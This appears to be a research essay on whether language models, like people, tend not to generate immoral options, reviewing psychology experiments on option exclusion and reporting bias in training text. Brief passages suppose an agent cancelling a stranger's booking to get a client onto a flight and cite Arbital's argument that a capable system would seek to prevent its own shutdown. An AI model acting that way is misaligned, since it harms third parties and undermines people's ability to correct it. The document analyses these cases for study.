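# Do language models inherit the human tendency not to consider immoral options?

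## What it means for an option not to be considered

People solving a problem think of only a few of the things they could do, and immoral actions are often not among them. Phillips (2017), in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, gives the example of a traveller whose car breaks down on the way to the airport. Calling a friend, hailing a taxi and finding public transport quickly come to mind. Selling the car to someone in return for a lift does not, and neither does hijacking a passing car, although that is physically possible and might well be quicker than waiting for a taxi. Phillips thinks the traveller never considers the crimes, rather than listing everything technically possible and then ruling them out. *Option exclusion* here means that a person never considers a physically available action, and so never weighs or rejects it.

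Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, much of it written by people. If immoral options tend not to occur to people, they may be scarce in what people write about solving problems, and a model trained on that writing may leave them out too. This is a guess, and there are reasons to doubt it. People also write crime novels and court reports, and the companies that build language models train them further, partly to steer them away from harmful suggestions. If a model is asked about the broken-down car and answers "call a taxi", that doesn't settle much, because it could have arrived at that answer in several quite different ways.

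### Generating, evaluating and choosing

Most experiments on decision-making give participants a set of options and study how they choose among them. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, point out that in everyday life people usually have to come up with the options themselves, as the traveller does. They define an option as a mental representation of a candidate for goal-directed action, which is different from a physical possibility. Someone who thinks of visiting a museum tomorrow, unaware that it will be closed, has generated an option that cannot succeed. Hijacking the next car is possible for the traveller whether or not she thinks of it, but it becomes an option only when it occurs to her as something she might do. Picturing a hijacking because she saw one in a film is not enough. Philosophers have also mostly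 taken the set of options as given, and *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, describes philosophical work on where options come from as scarce.

*Evidence for Dynamic Consideration Set Construction in Open-Ended Problems* (Nelle and Cushman, 2022) divides a decision into generating some options, evaluating them and choosing the best. The options a person evaluates are the *consideration set*. According to *Bounded Rationality I* (Dean, 2022), marketing researchers have used the idea since the 1960s to describe the products a shopper chooses among while ignoring the rest. The set is usually small. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues), people asked to report everything that had come to mind before a decision typically listed two to four items.

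A simulation by Morris and colleagues suggests why considering only a few options can be useful. Their simulated agent had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out how good an action was in the present circumstances (its *context-specific value*) took one unit, and carrying an action out took 25. If the agent evaluated all 1,000 actions, it had time to carry out only one, the best. If it evaluated none and relied on stored estimates of how good each action usually is (*cached values*), it could act 41 times, but its choices were not very good. When the stored estimates were an imperfect guide to the present, the agent did best by using them to pick between 2 and 12 candidates and evaluating only those.

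Generation and evaluation can also alternate. Nelle and Cushman model a person who evaluates one option and then decides whether to settle for the best so far or to bring up another. With a single option left to examine, the rule is to go on only if

E[max(V_best, V_next)] > V_best + c

where V_best is the value of the best option so far, V_next is the value of the remaining one (of which the person has only a rough estimate), and c is the cost of evaluating it. A search of this kind tends to end just after a good option turns up, and the people in their experiments were indeed more likely to stop after a good one. This is awkward for anyone who wants to study missing options. A traveller who thinks of a taxi straight away and stops there has not considered hijacking, but she has not considered the bus either, and morality may have nothing to do with it. If there are no taxis and her phone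 is dead, she keeps looking, and what she thinks of then may be less respectable.

### Absent, rejected and unreported options

Ana, Ben and Carla each broke down on the same road and took a taxi. Hijacking a car never crossed Ana's mind, so for her it was an *absent option*, one she did not generate at all. Ben thought of it for a second but decided against it because it would be wrong, so for him it was a *rejected option*. Carla also considered it but never revealed that she had, so for her it was an *unreported option*. An observer who knows only that all three took taxis cannot tell which of them considered hijacking a car.

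We can't tell from Carla's silence what she thought of the idea. She may have rejected it as firmly as Ben did and thought it not worth mentioning, or she may have kept it in reserve in case the taxi didn't come. Ben's reasons matter too. If he had rejected the idea only because a police car was passing, he would be more dangerous to people he met when no police were around.

The difference between Ana and Ben also arises outside this example. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice* describes vegans to whom eating animal products does not occur when they choose a meal, and distinguishes this from considering the option and rejecting it. It is hard to tell which has happened in a given case. Morris and colleagues told their participants to list even the options they had quickly rejected, but concede that people may remember their own decisions imperfectly. Ben may have forgotten a thought he dropped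 within half a second by the time anyone asks. Kalis and colleagues add that people may already evaluate options to some extent while forming them. If so, some options that seem never to have occurred to someone could have been rejected too early and too quickly for the person to notice.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a whole word or a fragment of one). It learns these probabilities during *pretraining*, when developers run it over an immense collection of text; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions. At each point the model predicts the next word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually followed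 slightly more probable. After enough training, the text "My car broke down, so I called a" yields high probabilities for "friend" and "taxi" and tiny ones for almost everything else. The resulting *base model* continues a text in the manner of the texts it learned from.

Sampling turns the probabilities into an answer. The software draws one word at random, the likelier words more often, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the word after that. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

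P(answer | question) = P(word 1 | question) × P(word 2 | question, word 1) × …

A model can answer the same question differently on different runs. An answer that recommends hijacking the next car has some probability, perhaps one in a thousand or one in many billions. Much software discards the least likely words before sampling, which can make such an answer impossible. Apart from such cases, an option can be absent only from the answers someone has examined, not from a list inside the model. Ten answers without a hijacking are therefore weak evidence, and the number needed depends on how rare an option one hopes to detect.

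*Post-training* is further training that developers use to change the base model's behaviour. They may train it to imitate chosen examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others based on human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. It is not obvious in advance how this changes the probability that the model mentions the hijacking. Raters who dislike seeing a crime among the suggestions would lower it, but raters who like a stern warning could favour answers that mention the hijacking in order to condemn it. A reward for task success alone would favour whatever gets the traveller onto the plane.

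Many recent models also write intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace* or "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints two responses to a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answers "sugar cube" and defends this line by line. A reasoning model tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and then answers "a coffee bean". Its trace shows that it generated and rejected the pencil and the candle, which are unreported options to a reader who sees only the final answer. We can't tell from the first model's answer whether it ever considered coffee. Even a trace may be incomplete, since a model's internal computation might represent an option that the trace leaves out.

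Developers can also connect a model to tools, such as a web browser, and let it pursue a goal over many steps. The model then works as an *agent*, and its options are the actions it can take. For example, an agent asked to get a client onto a full flight could cancel a stranger's reservation if it had access to the booking system.

### Three claims in one question

The question of whether language models inherit the human tendency combines three claims. The first is that models omit immoral options, the second is that they do so in the way people do, and the third is that pretraining text is the cause. The second and third claims require the first, but neither follows from it, and either could be true without the other.

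Evidence that models omit immoral options would have to come from problems that an immoral action would plainly solve. Over many attempts, the action should appear in neither the answers nor the traces. The model should also show, when asked directly, that it knows a car can be hijacked, and it should suggest harmless ideas that are just as unusual, such as flagging down a delivery van. Otherwise, ignorance or a preference for common answers could explain the omission. If the model regularly considers hijacking in its traces and rejects it, the claim is false, even if hijacking never appears in its final answers. The request also shouldn't invite immoral options. The dataset for *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) came from a prompt that told versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o to list relevant actions, "even those that might be morally wrong or unethical", so it can't show what the models would have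 offered without that instruction.

Likeness to people is a stricter test, because the human tendency has specific features. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, conclude that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. Phillips and Knobe (2018), in *The psychological representation of modality*, list five options for a traveller who needs to get to the airport and suggest that only the taxi and the friend would be considered. Stealing a car would be left out, as would levitating and persuading the airport to delay the flight. They hold that this happens non-consciously and inflexibly, so that people tend to pass over immoral possibilities even when they could see, on reflection, that there is no good reason to. However, Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is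 possible*, compared hurried judgements with considered ones and found that time to reflect weakens the tendency.

To resemble people in this respect, a model would have to leave out bad bargains, such as selling the car, as well as crimes. It would also have to usually leave out the crimes even when a user wanted them, as a novelist stuck on a getaway scene might, but come up with them when it had room to reason. A model that freely lists foolish options and leaves out only what its developer's usage policy forbids would not resemble people in this way, even though its answers lack immoral options.

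The claim about pretraining can be tested on a base model. If the model leaves out hijacking but suggests it after further pretraining on text with more such solutions, the text is the likely cause. If the base model suggests hijacking and only the post-trained version does not, later training is responsible. However, developers often filter harmful content out of the data before pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so an omission in a base model might come from the filter rather than from the habits of human writers. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) describe a related tendency for models' answers to drift away from what is typical and towards an ideal. The drift grows with model size and with post-training, and they say that they can separate its possible origins "only coarsely so far". A similarity to people would not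 by itself point to pretraining either, because human raters may reward the kind of answer that people think of first, and a model could pick up the human pattern from them.

### Why the difference matters

When people only need a harmless answer, it makes little practical difference whether the model rejected a harmful option or never considered it. The difference matters more for an agent that plans and acts. An agent that never generates the option of cancelling a stranger's reservation does not depend on a later check to stop it, but one that generates the option must reject it every time, even when the flight is full and nothing else has worked.

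Arbital, a reference site with many pages on AI alignment, turns this into a general design rule. Its *Non-adversarial principle* holds that developers should not run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them and rely on the search failing, because it may cover strategies of a kind they did not imagine. Outside barriers, like the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, are still worth building, but the plan should never need them. A companion page, *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, distinguishes a system that aims for the right outcome in some domain, a system that does not think about the domain at all, and a system that would act badly if nobody prevented it. Ben, who turned the hijacking down because it was wrong, is roughly the directed case, Ana is the limited one, and a would-be hijacker who finds the car doors locked is the opposed one. On this view, Ben's way of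 being safe is fine, provided his values are sound. A design is precarious when only an outside filter keeps a harmful plan from being carried out.

Absence also has weaknesses. If somebody suggests the hijacking to Ana, whether she does it depends on how she evaluates it. If Nelle and Cushman are right that people widen their search when the early options disappoint, and if agents do something similar, an option that is absent from easy problems may turn up in hard ones. Arbital describes a further difficulty with designing absence into a system. A sufficiently capable system that searches in general for ways to fetch coffee will by default also search for ways to prevent its own shutdown, since it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. Keeping the shutdown button out of its thinking altogether may not work, because the best model of its environment includes the button.

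## How people leave immoral options out

### Hurried and considered judgements

The best-known experiments on option exclusion did not ask anybody to come up with an option. Phillips and Cushman gave people short stories about someone with a problem, showed them things that person might do, and asked whether each was possible or impossible. In one story the stranded traveller is a man called Josh, whose car has broken down near a busy intersection. The actions were of five types, and Phillips (2017), in a blog post about the work, gives an example of each:

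| Type of action | Something Josh might do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hail a taxi at the intersection |
| Improbable | Fix the car by banging on it |
| Physically impossible | Teleport to the airport |
| Immoral | Sneak onto public transportation |
| Irrational | Sell the car for a ride to the airport |

The stories included 144 actions in total. Half of the participants had less than 1.5 seconds for each answer, while the other half could reflect for as long as they liked. The fast answers should show what people treat as possible by default, because the time limit left little time for reasoning.

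Participants called the ordinary actions possible whether they hurried or reflected. According to Phillips, those who reflected also rarely called the immoral and irrational actions impossible, but those who hurried did so almost 40% of the time. Phillips adds in the blog post that hurrying affected judgments about the irrational actions less than judgments about the immoral ones.

Hurried participants called immoral actions such as sneaking onto a bus impossible 40 per cent of the time. That is a high error rate for actions that are plainly possible, but participants still called them possible more often than not. The title of Phillips's summary, *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, therefore overstates the result.

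Phillips thinks improbability alone cannot explain why immoral actions seem impossible. In an essay that Big Think republished from Aeon, he describes how he and Cushman compared the immoral actions with improbable but harmless ones, such as convincing the airport to delay the flight. The effect was specific to the immoral actions.

Later work from his laboratory is less clear-cut. Acierno, Mischel and Phillips (2022) write in *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* that people's default sense of what is possible often excludes improbable events as well. They also assembled a larger set of 240 actions and had a separate group rate them. The raters found the immoral actions almost as improbable as the ones written to be improbable, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .07). These ratings don't overturn the 2017 comparison, but they show how hard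 it is to write an immoral action that people don't also consider unlikely.

### Whether "impossible" is only a quick "no"

When someone drives through a red light, a bystander may say "you can't do that". Phillips argues in the Aeon essay that the bystander isn't only saying the driver did wrong, since "you shouldn't do that" would be enough to say so. A sceptic could reply that "can't" often just means "not allowed", and that a participant with one second to answer may interpret "possible" the same way.

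Phillips and Cushman repeated the experiment, asking what the person in the story "could", "might" or "may" do, and found similar results. The results for "could" and "may" are weak evidence against the sceptic, because both words can express permission. "Might" seldom does, so its result is harder to explain away. But when participants were hurried, their answers to all these questions also moved closer to their answers about what the person *ought* to do. This could be evidence that morality shapes the default sense of what is possible, or that people in a hurry answer "no" to anything that strikes them as bad, whatever the question.

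Acierno and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on this point, though their main questions were about morality. In one of their 12 stories, Emily has baked a birthday cake for her son's class and notices just before serving it that it contains nuts, which one child is allergic to. She could serve ice cream instead (ordinary), lie that the cake is nut-free (immoral), discover a nut-free cake in the house (improbable), postpone the party for a month (irrational) or zap the nuts out of the cake (impossible). Each participant was assigned one of five questions, such as whether the action was morally acceptable or whether the person should do it, and answered it for all 240 actions. Some participants had about a second and a half per action, and others had unlimited time.

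The researchers then worked out, for each action, the proportion of people who said yes to each question, and correlated these proportions between questions. If two questions get the same pattern of answers, the correlation is close to 1. For the immoral actions, the average correlation was .226 when people answered slowly and .829 when they answered quickly. With time to think, people distinguish between what is acceptable and what someone should do. In a hurry, they give nearly the same answers to both. (The researchers counted any quick answer as fast, even from people told to take their time, but they report that sorting by the original groups gives similar patterns.)

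Acierno and colleagues conclude that people share a default form of moral judgement, which becomes more differentiated with thought. Their results do not fit the idea that a quick "no" expresses only moral disapproval, because hurried participants were also more likely to call improbable, irrational and impossible actions impermissible, even though nobody morally objects to something like finding a spare cake. But people would also produce this pattern if they quickly said "no" to anything bad or strange, and a yes-or-no answer can't show whether they believe an action is impossible or are reluctant to say yes to it.

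One way around the problem is to ask people whether someone was forced to act, because the question doesn't mention possibility. Roughly, a person is forced to do something if there is nothing else she could have done. If people don't count immoral alternatives as real possibilities, they should be more likely to say that someone was forced when the only alternatives were immoral. Phillips and Cushman tested whether these judgements match people's reflective sense of what is possible or their hurried one. Phillips says the evidence overwhelmingly favours the hurried one.

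A later study by Bernhard, LeBaron and Phillips found that people's judgements of whether someone was forced to act depend on both how good and how common the alternatives are. The study is summarised in *Latest works*, the publication list of Phillips's laboratory at Dartmouth. Its finding fits the idea that whether people treat something as possible depends on both how likely and how good it is.

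However, judgements about whether someone was forced to act are delicate evidence. In *Sticky situations* (2018), Mandelkern and Phillips discuss a ship's captain who throws passengers overboard. People tend to deny that someone was forced to do something that violates a norm. But this tendency seems to disappear when people are asked whether something forced the captain to act, rather than whether the captain was forced to act. They attribute the difference to where each sentence directs attention. If they are right, the grammar of the question can change which alternatives people consider.

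### Children, and a replication about war

Acierno and colleagues also review studies in which three- to five-year-olds said that immoral actions such as stealing are impossible and would require magic. They said this about as often as they did for violations of physical law. Adults who have time to think don't make this mistake. Adults' hurried answers may therefore remain from an early way of thinking that people learn to correct, though the same quick reluctance to say yes could affect answers at both ages.

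In *The moral landscape of war*, Watkins and Brandt (2019) repeated the adult experiment as a registered report, in which a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect data. They replicated the original effect and found that it varied with how immoral the action was, so that killing a person and torturing a child got different responses. An average such as Phillips's 40% therefore covers actions that people treat quite differently, and the rate for petty wrongs may be a poor guide to the rate for atrocities.

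Watkins and Brandt's main prediction was about war, where soldiers may kill enemy combatants but not civilians. If the default sense of what is possible followed the rules of the situation, a story about war should make killing a combatant seem possible even to a reader in a hurry. They report that the war setting did not affect the judgements as they had expected. The default may rely on a general judgement about killing that people form in peacetime and are slow to adapt. Or people who have never fought may find it hard to adopt a soldier's rules from a short story. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the assumption that people quickly adjust what they treat as possible to what is permissible in the circumstances.

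The replication atlas of FORRT, a project on reproducible research, lists this as the only replication of Phillips and Cushman. The basic effect therefore has independent support from one other study.

### Cached value brings options to mind

These experiments suggest what people exclude but not how. Morris and colleagues propose a mechanism with two stages, based on the difference between cached value (how good an action usually is) and context-specific value (how good it is now). In the first stage, K actions come to mind, each with a probability proportional to its cached value:

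P(A_i comes to mind) ∝ V̂(A_i)

In the second stage, the person chooses one of those K actions with a probability proportional to its value in the present context C_j:

P(A_i is chosen) ∝ V(A_i, C_j)

In an invented example, the stranded traveller has four possible actions, with cached values of 50 for taking a taxi, 35 for calling a friend, 14 for taking a bus and 1 for hijacking a car. Hijacking will be her first thought one time in a hundred. If she has already thought of the taxi and the friend, only the bus and the hijacking remain, and the chance that she thinks of hijacking next is 1 in 15. So in this model, an option with a low cached value comes to mind rarely and late, but it is excluded only if its value is zero.

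Now suppose the traveller has a dying passenger in the car. Hijacking may then have the highest context-specific value of the four options, but that value doesn't affect the first stage, so she may never consider hijacking. Morris and colleagues accept this drawback because the process saves effort in ordinary situations.

How much people lose by overlooking options depends on how well the cached values predict the present ones. Morris and colleagues varied the correlation between the two from .25 to 1 in the simulation where considering 2 to 12 of 1,000 actions worked best. When the correlation was 1, meaning the context never changed, acting on habit alone was best. Evaluating every action was never best, and drawing candidates by cached value was always much better than drawing them at random. With only 20 possible actions, evaluating them all became more reasonable, especially when carrying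 out an action took a long time. People might therefore overlook fewer options when an important decision has few possible answers.

### Dinner after dental surgery

To test whether people think this way, Morris and colleagues needed a decision in which the two kinds of value differ. They asked participants to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, contained seeds or needed much chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed up to eight foods that had come to mind and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it in general and on how good it would be that night. The researchers analysed the answers of 185 people and found that the two ratings were almost unrelated (r = .072), as the study required.

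Participants mostly thought of food they liked. For general liking, 66% of the listed foods scored above the midpoint of the scale and 13% below it. For suitability for the evening, 49% scored above and 33% below, so a third of the foods that came to mind were poor choices for someone who had just had surgery. In a model with both ratings, the standardised effect on whether a food came to mind was .47 for general value and .16 for context-specific value. Morris and colleagues suggest that the smaller effect may arise because people searched their memory for foods that are crispy or dry.

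The researchers could not observe which foods participants had failed to think of, so they used further assumptions to estimate a quantity proportional to the probability that a food would come to mind. The study is still good evidence that people think of things that are usually good even when they are bad in the current situation. It was the first of nine experiments with 3,972 participants in total. Morris and colleagues also cite research in which patients with damage to a brain region crucial for storing values had trouble generating options.

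The dental-surgery study doesn't involve morality. Applying its finding about dinner to hijacking a car assumes that immoral actions have low cached values, and it isn't obvious how they would get them. A cached value is an average over past experience, and most travellers have never hijacked a car. Their estimate would have to come from something else, perhaps smaller wrongs that ended badly or what other people say about such acts.

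Some immoral actions may well have high cached values. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) begins with a hungry office worker who sees a candy bar on a colleague's desk, and suggests that taking it may not seem possible to many people at first. On the two-stage model, whether the worker thinks of taking it should depend on their past. Someone who has often taken sweets from other people's desks, enjoyed them and got away with it should think of it at once. The mechanism leaves out actions that have usually not been worth doing, and it leaves out immoral actions only for that reason.

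### Why value matters when there is nothing to decide

Participants who read about Josh had no decision of their own to make, so it is odd that an action's value would affect whether they called it possible. In a 2019 review of work across the cognitive sciences, Phillips and colleagues propose that people draw on the same biased set of possible actions in many tasks, including causal reasoning and moral judgement. They suggest that this set favours generally useful actions because its main function is plausibly to help people make decisions. On this theory, readers use a mechanism suited to their own choices to judge what Josh could do, and that mechanism does not readily bring to mind actions like sneaking onto a bus.

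In a commentary on Phillips and colleagues, Flores-Kanter (2020) notes that their model uses only an action's probability and value, and argues that it should also include affect (feelings). Disgust or fear might keep an action out of mind even when it is likely and useful.

Phillips offers a second, social reason in the Aeon essay. A person who constantly considered that others might lie to her, steal from her or intentionally hurt her would find it hard to trust anyone or make plans with them. This reason covers only wrongs done to other people, while the theory about decisions covers any action that is usually a bad idea, including selling a car for one lift, which harms nobody but Josh. That theory explains more of the data, since hurried participants also called irrational actions impossible more often. But the effect was larger for immoral actions, so morality may matter beyond whether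 an action is useful.

### What people put on their lists

The evidence closest to the original question comes from studies in which people write down their own options. In *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022) gave 477 people a selection from 18 problems, some everyday and some unusual. In one, the participant's partner is ill and needs a medication that they can't afford and their insurance doesn't cover. In another, a friend has her arm trapped in a crevice on a hike, and there is no phone service. The instructions did not exclude any options, so participants could suggest stealing the drug. They wrote down six or eight options for each problem, one after another.

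Srinivasan and colleagues used a language model to turn the answers into numerical coordinates, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. Participants' first ideas resembled each other more than their later ones did. The correlation between an option's place in the list and the distance between participants' answers was .91, .98 and .82 in the three experiments. Participants also rated how good each of their options was in the second experiment, and how rational in the third. Both average ratings fell steadily along the list, with correlations of about −.99 and −.95. These correlations are so high partly because the researchers first averaged over all participants and problems at each position, so they don't mean that anyone could predict how good a particular person's third idea would be.

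Participants in the third experiment also rated how moral their options were. According to a footnote, the other ratings showed similar patterns, which implies that the average morality of the options also fell as the lists went on. Srinivasan and colleagues don't report how many options were immoral, however. The average could have fallen because a few people ended with theft or fraud, or because many ended with slightly shabby ideas.

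Later ideas also became more general and more alike from one problem to the next. One participant's answers about the trapped arm began with the most drastic, "cut her arm off", went on to asking friends for help, and included "do nothing" and "daydream". Some late ideas may have got low ratings because they were useless rather than immoral.

Srinivasan and colleagues relate their results to earlier studies of narrower questions, including one by Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2020). They summarize this research as showing that people tend to think of options that have been valuable in the past, that are likely, and that are easy to retrieve from memory. All three biases would make people less likely to think of most crimes as solutions to everyday problems, and none of them is specifically moral.

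The Aeon essay describes a study aimed more directly at immoral options. Participants read about a person who needed $1,000 at short notice and said what that person could do, or would do. The researchers kept asking for more answers until they had at least five. Participants then rated how moral each solution would be. According to Phillips, people rarely suggested anything immoral, and did so only after being made to think hard about other possibilities. He gives no figures in the essay, so "rarely" could mean one answer in ten or one in a hundred.

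The late position matters because people on their own usually consider only two to four options. An immoral option that someone lists fifth, at an experimenter's request, would probably not have occurred to them if they had been free to stop. The study is therefore some evidence that people leave out immoral options in ordinary life, and also evidence that mild pressure can bring those options to mind.

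### From "impossible" to "never considered"

In the experiments on possibility, participants saw the immoral action on a screen, so they all considered it at least briefly. None of them could be like Ana, the traveller to whom hijacking never occurred. The experiments show how people respond to an option that someone else has raised, and it takes a further inference to conclude that they would not have thought of it themselves.

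Phillips takes this step with an example of his own, in which the traveller takes a taxi to the airport and leaves without paying. He thinks most readers will not have thought of this option, and did not regard it as possible until he mentioned it. He argues that their good character doesn't explain this, because it would explain why they wouldn't leave without paying, but not why the idea didn't occur to them. He also thinks they would have been just as unlikely to think of it for a stranger whose character they didn't know. The first argument assumes that the idea didn't occur to them, but some readers may have had it and dropped it at once, as Ben did with the hijacking. The second argument fits the $1,000 study, which was about somebody else.

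In a closer test, one group would list solutions to Josh's problem, and another would judge in a hurry whether those same solutions are possible. If people leave actions off their lists because they treat them as impossible, the actions that the hurried group most often calls impossible should be the rarest on the lists, even among equally unusual actions. If they weren't, the hurried judgements would be evidence of how people answer questions, but little evidence of what comes to mind.

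Lists have a weakness too, because people may not write down everything they think of. In one of several checks on their method, Morris and colleagues found that people reported more options when they had more time to consider, which suggests that the reports reflect real thinking. But while people have little reason to hide that they thought of soup, a participant who thinks of robbing a shop to get $1,000 has a reason to keep quiet, since others might judge her for the thought alone. *Inverse option generation*, by Acierno, Kennedy and colleagues, shows that people can infer someone's values from the options that came to her mind, even if she didn't choose them.

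Embarrassment could explain both findings of the $1,000 study. Participants may have thought of immoral answers early but been reluctant to write them down. The answers would be rare because many participants left them out, and late because the others included them only after running out of respectable ones. The hurried judgements are less open to this objection because managing an impression takes time, but they have a different weakness, which is that the experimenter supplied the options. The two methods together make a better case than either alone, though the case still rests on different people solving different problems.

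It is also uncertain how far the results extend to other populations. Acierno and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States online, and Morris and colleagues also studied US residents. People who regularly steal for income would be a useful comparison, because under the two-stage model their cached values should bring theft to mind early.

People do sometimes think readily about immoral actions. In Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Cushman and Phillips suggest that people switch between two ways of thinking. Morality constrains the first, which people use to govern their own actions and to think about those of people close to them. The second lets them contemplate immoral behaviour in others, because, as Phillips puts it, it would be a terrible idea never to consider that anything bad could happen to you. This division doesn't fit the experiments neatly,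 because participants seem to have thought in the constrained way about Josh and the person who needs $1,000, who are both strangers. Perhaps the difference depends on the task, and people think of crimes when looking for dangers but not when looking for solutions. For example, someone buying a bicycle lock thinks of theft straight away, but may not think of stealing a bicycle when she needs one.

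## What written text records about immoral actions

People learn which actions tend to work out partly by trying them, but a base model learns about taking taxis or stealing only from text. How readily it suggests hijacking a car therefore depends on how people write about hijackings, which they do quite differently in travel advice and in crime novels.

### What advice leaves out

Suppose someone writes a web page about what to do when your car breaks down on the way to the airport. The page will include only options that occur to the writer and that she is willing to publish. The human studies suggest that many crimes don't occur to people at all. A writer who did think of hijacking a car would almost certainly leave it out, and if she didn't, an editor or forum moderator would probably delete it.

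The finished page is the same whether Ana, Ben or Carla wrote it, so a model can't learn from it which of them did. The model learns only that answers to this kind of question suggest taxis and hardly ever suggest hijacking. If one piece of advice in 200 includes an immoral option, a base model that predicts advice well should include one about as often. It would inherit the omission without judging that hijacking is wrong. It could even omit immoral options more often than people do in their own thinking, because published advice lacks the immoral ideas that writers kept to themselves as well as those they never had.

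### More murdering than breathing

Most text isn't advice, however, and people write about crimes far more often than they commit them. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme call the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it *reporting bias*. They looked up phrases in Google's counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times. Writers described people as late about 15 times as often as on time. Motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes per mile travelled in the United States, but plane crashes appeared in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

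Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People rarely mention that someone was breathing, for example, because listeners don't need to be told. People also write about what interests them and their readers, such as murder.

News coverage has the same slant. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares the number of deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with the number of articles that mentioned each cause. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and got 7% of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, the ratio was over 18,000.

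In the stranded traveller's case, this bias counteracts the tendency of advice to leave out immoral options. If she takes a taxi and catches her flight, she has nothing to write about. If she hijacks a car, reporters will cover it, a court will keep a record, and a novelist may borrow the idea. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) adds that unlikely events may be overrepresented in text, whereas impossible ones are nearly absent. People who answer quickly often call immoral actions such as car theft impossible, but these appear in text far more often than truly impossible actions such as teleporting.

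### Whether models repeat the bias

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) had three early language models complete sentences such as "The person is ___" and compared the scores the models gave various verbs with published statistics on American life. The ratios below are calculated from their figures.

| Source | Being murdered compared with breathing |
|---|---|
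| American life | 1 to about 150 billion |
| Google's text counts | 8.5 to 1 |
| BERT | 2.5 to 1 |
| RoBERTa | 9.7 to 1 |
| GPT-2 | 4.6 to 1 |

Shwartz and Choi counted "killed" as a form of "murdered", which inflates these ratios, and they warn that a model's scores are not estimates of real frequencies. For this pair of verbs, BERT's and GPT-2's scores were less distorted than the text counts. Across all the actions tested, however, the study's three models were further from reality than the counts, mostly because they exaggerated very rare events. For example, in one of GPT-2's continuations of a story in which a man turns on a tap, the man's blood sprays everywhere.

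These models were tiny by current standards, and size seems to reduce some kinds of reporting bias. "Green banana" is more common in books than "yellow banana", because writers don't bother to mention that a banana is yellow. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of 521 objects. For objects with one typical colour, the most frequent phrase in Google Books gave the right answer 44% of the time. The largest version of GPT-3 was right 82% of the time after seeing five examples. Its answers were also closer to human judgements than to the phrase counts, while the reverse was true of the smaller versions.

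Liu and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that their prompt asked about "most" bananas. Writers may seldom follow "most bananas are" with "green", even if they often write "green banana". A large model may have learned what people write in that kind of sentence.

People who caption a photograph of a match write something like "at the game today!" and don't count the spectators. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in one very large collection describe where things are in relation to each other. The models they tested, which process both images and text, were bad at counting and at spatial relations. Neither more data nor larger models fixed this by default, since larger collections of captions leave out the same details. Training on captions that people had written under instructions to include such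 details did help.

Hijacking seems to be a mixture of these two cases. Thousands of texts describe it, so a large model should have learned that it is a way to get a car. But few texts may give hijacking as the answer to a practical question, and more advice of the same kind would not change that.

### Reporting a crime and suggesting one

To suggest hijacking a car to a stranded traveller, a model has to connect the crime with her problem. A report that a man stole a car may not present the theft as a solution to a problem. The murder counts therefore overstate how much the text counteracts the human tendency not to consider immoral options.

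Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, come closer to this distinction. They used GPT-4o to sort three million web pages from three collections into safe pages, "topical" pages that discuss something harmful, and "toxic" pages that are harmful themselves. In FineWeb, which is filtered for training language models, 2.4% of pages were topical pages about illegal activities and 0.9% were toxic ones, such as guides to fraud and advertisements for drug markets. In Common Crawl, which is largely unfiltered, the figures were 0.6% and 0.8%. So filtering leaves a model with more discussion of crime relative to promotion of it. The figures are approximate because GPT-4o missed about a quarter of the toxic pages on illegal activities that human experts had identified.

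Even a toxic page may not connect an ordinary problem with an immoral way to solve it. A guide to card fraud is for readers who already have fraud in mind, and it doesn't suggest fraud to someone wondering how to pay for a plane ticket. Thrillers often make this connection, because their characters solve urgent problems by breaking the law. Warnings also make it in a small way. For example, a bus company's notice about fines for fare dodgers presents an immoral option alongside the ordinary one, though in order to discourage it.

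### The chance of an immoral option, genre by genre

Gordon and Van Durme expected reporting bias to vary by genre, and a model's suggestions should vary with it. If g stands for a genre, the chance of an immoral option is

P(immoral option | prompt) = Σ P(g | prompt) × P(immoral option | g)

where Σ means adding up over all genres. The first factor is how strongly the prompt points to the genre. The second is how often texts in that genre include such an option at this point. (Strictly, the second factor also depends on the prompt, since some problems have no immoral solution.)

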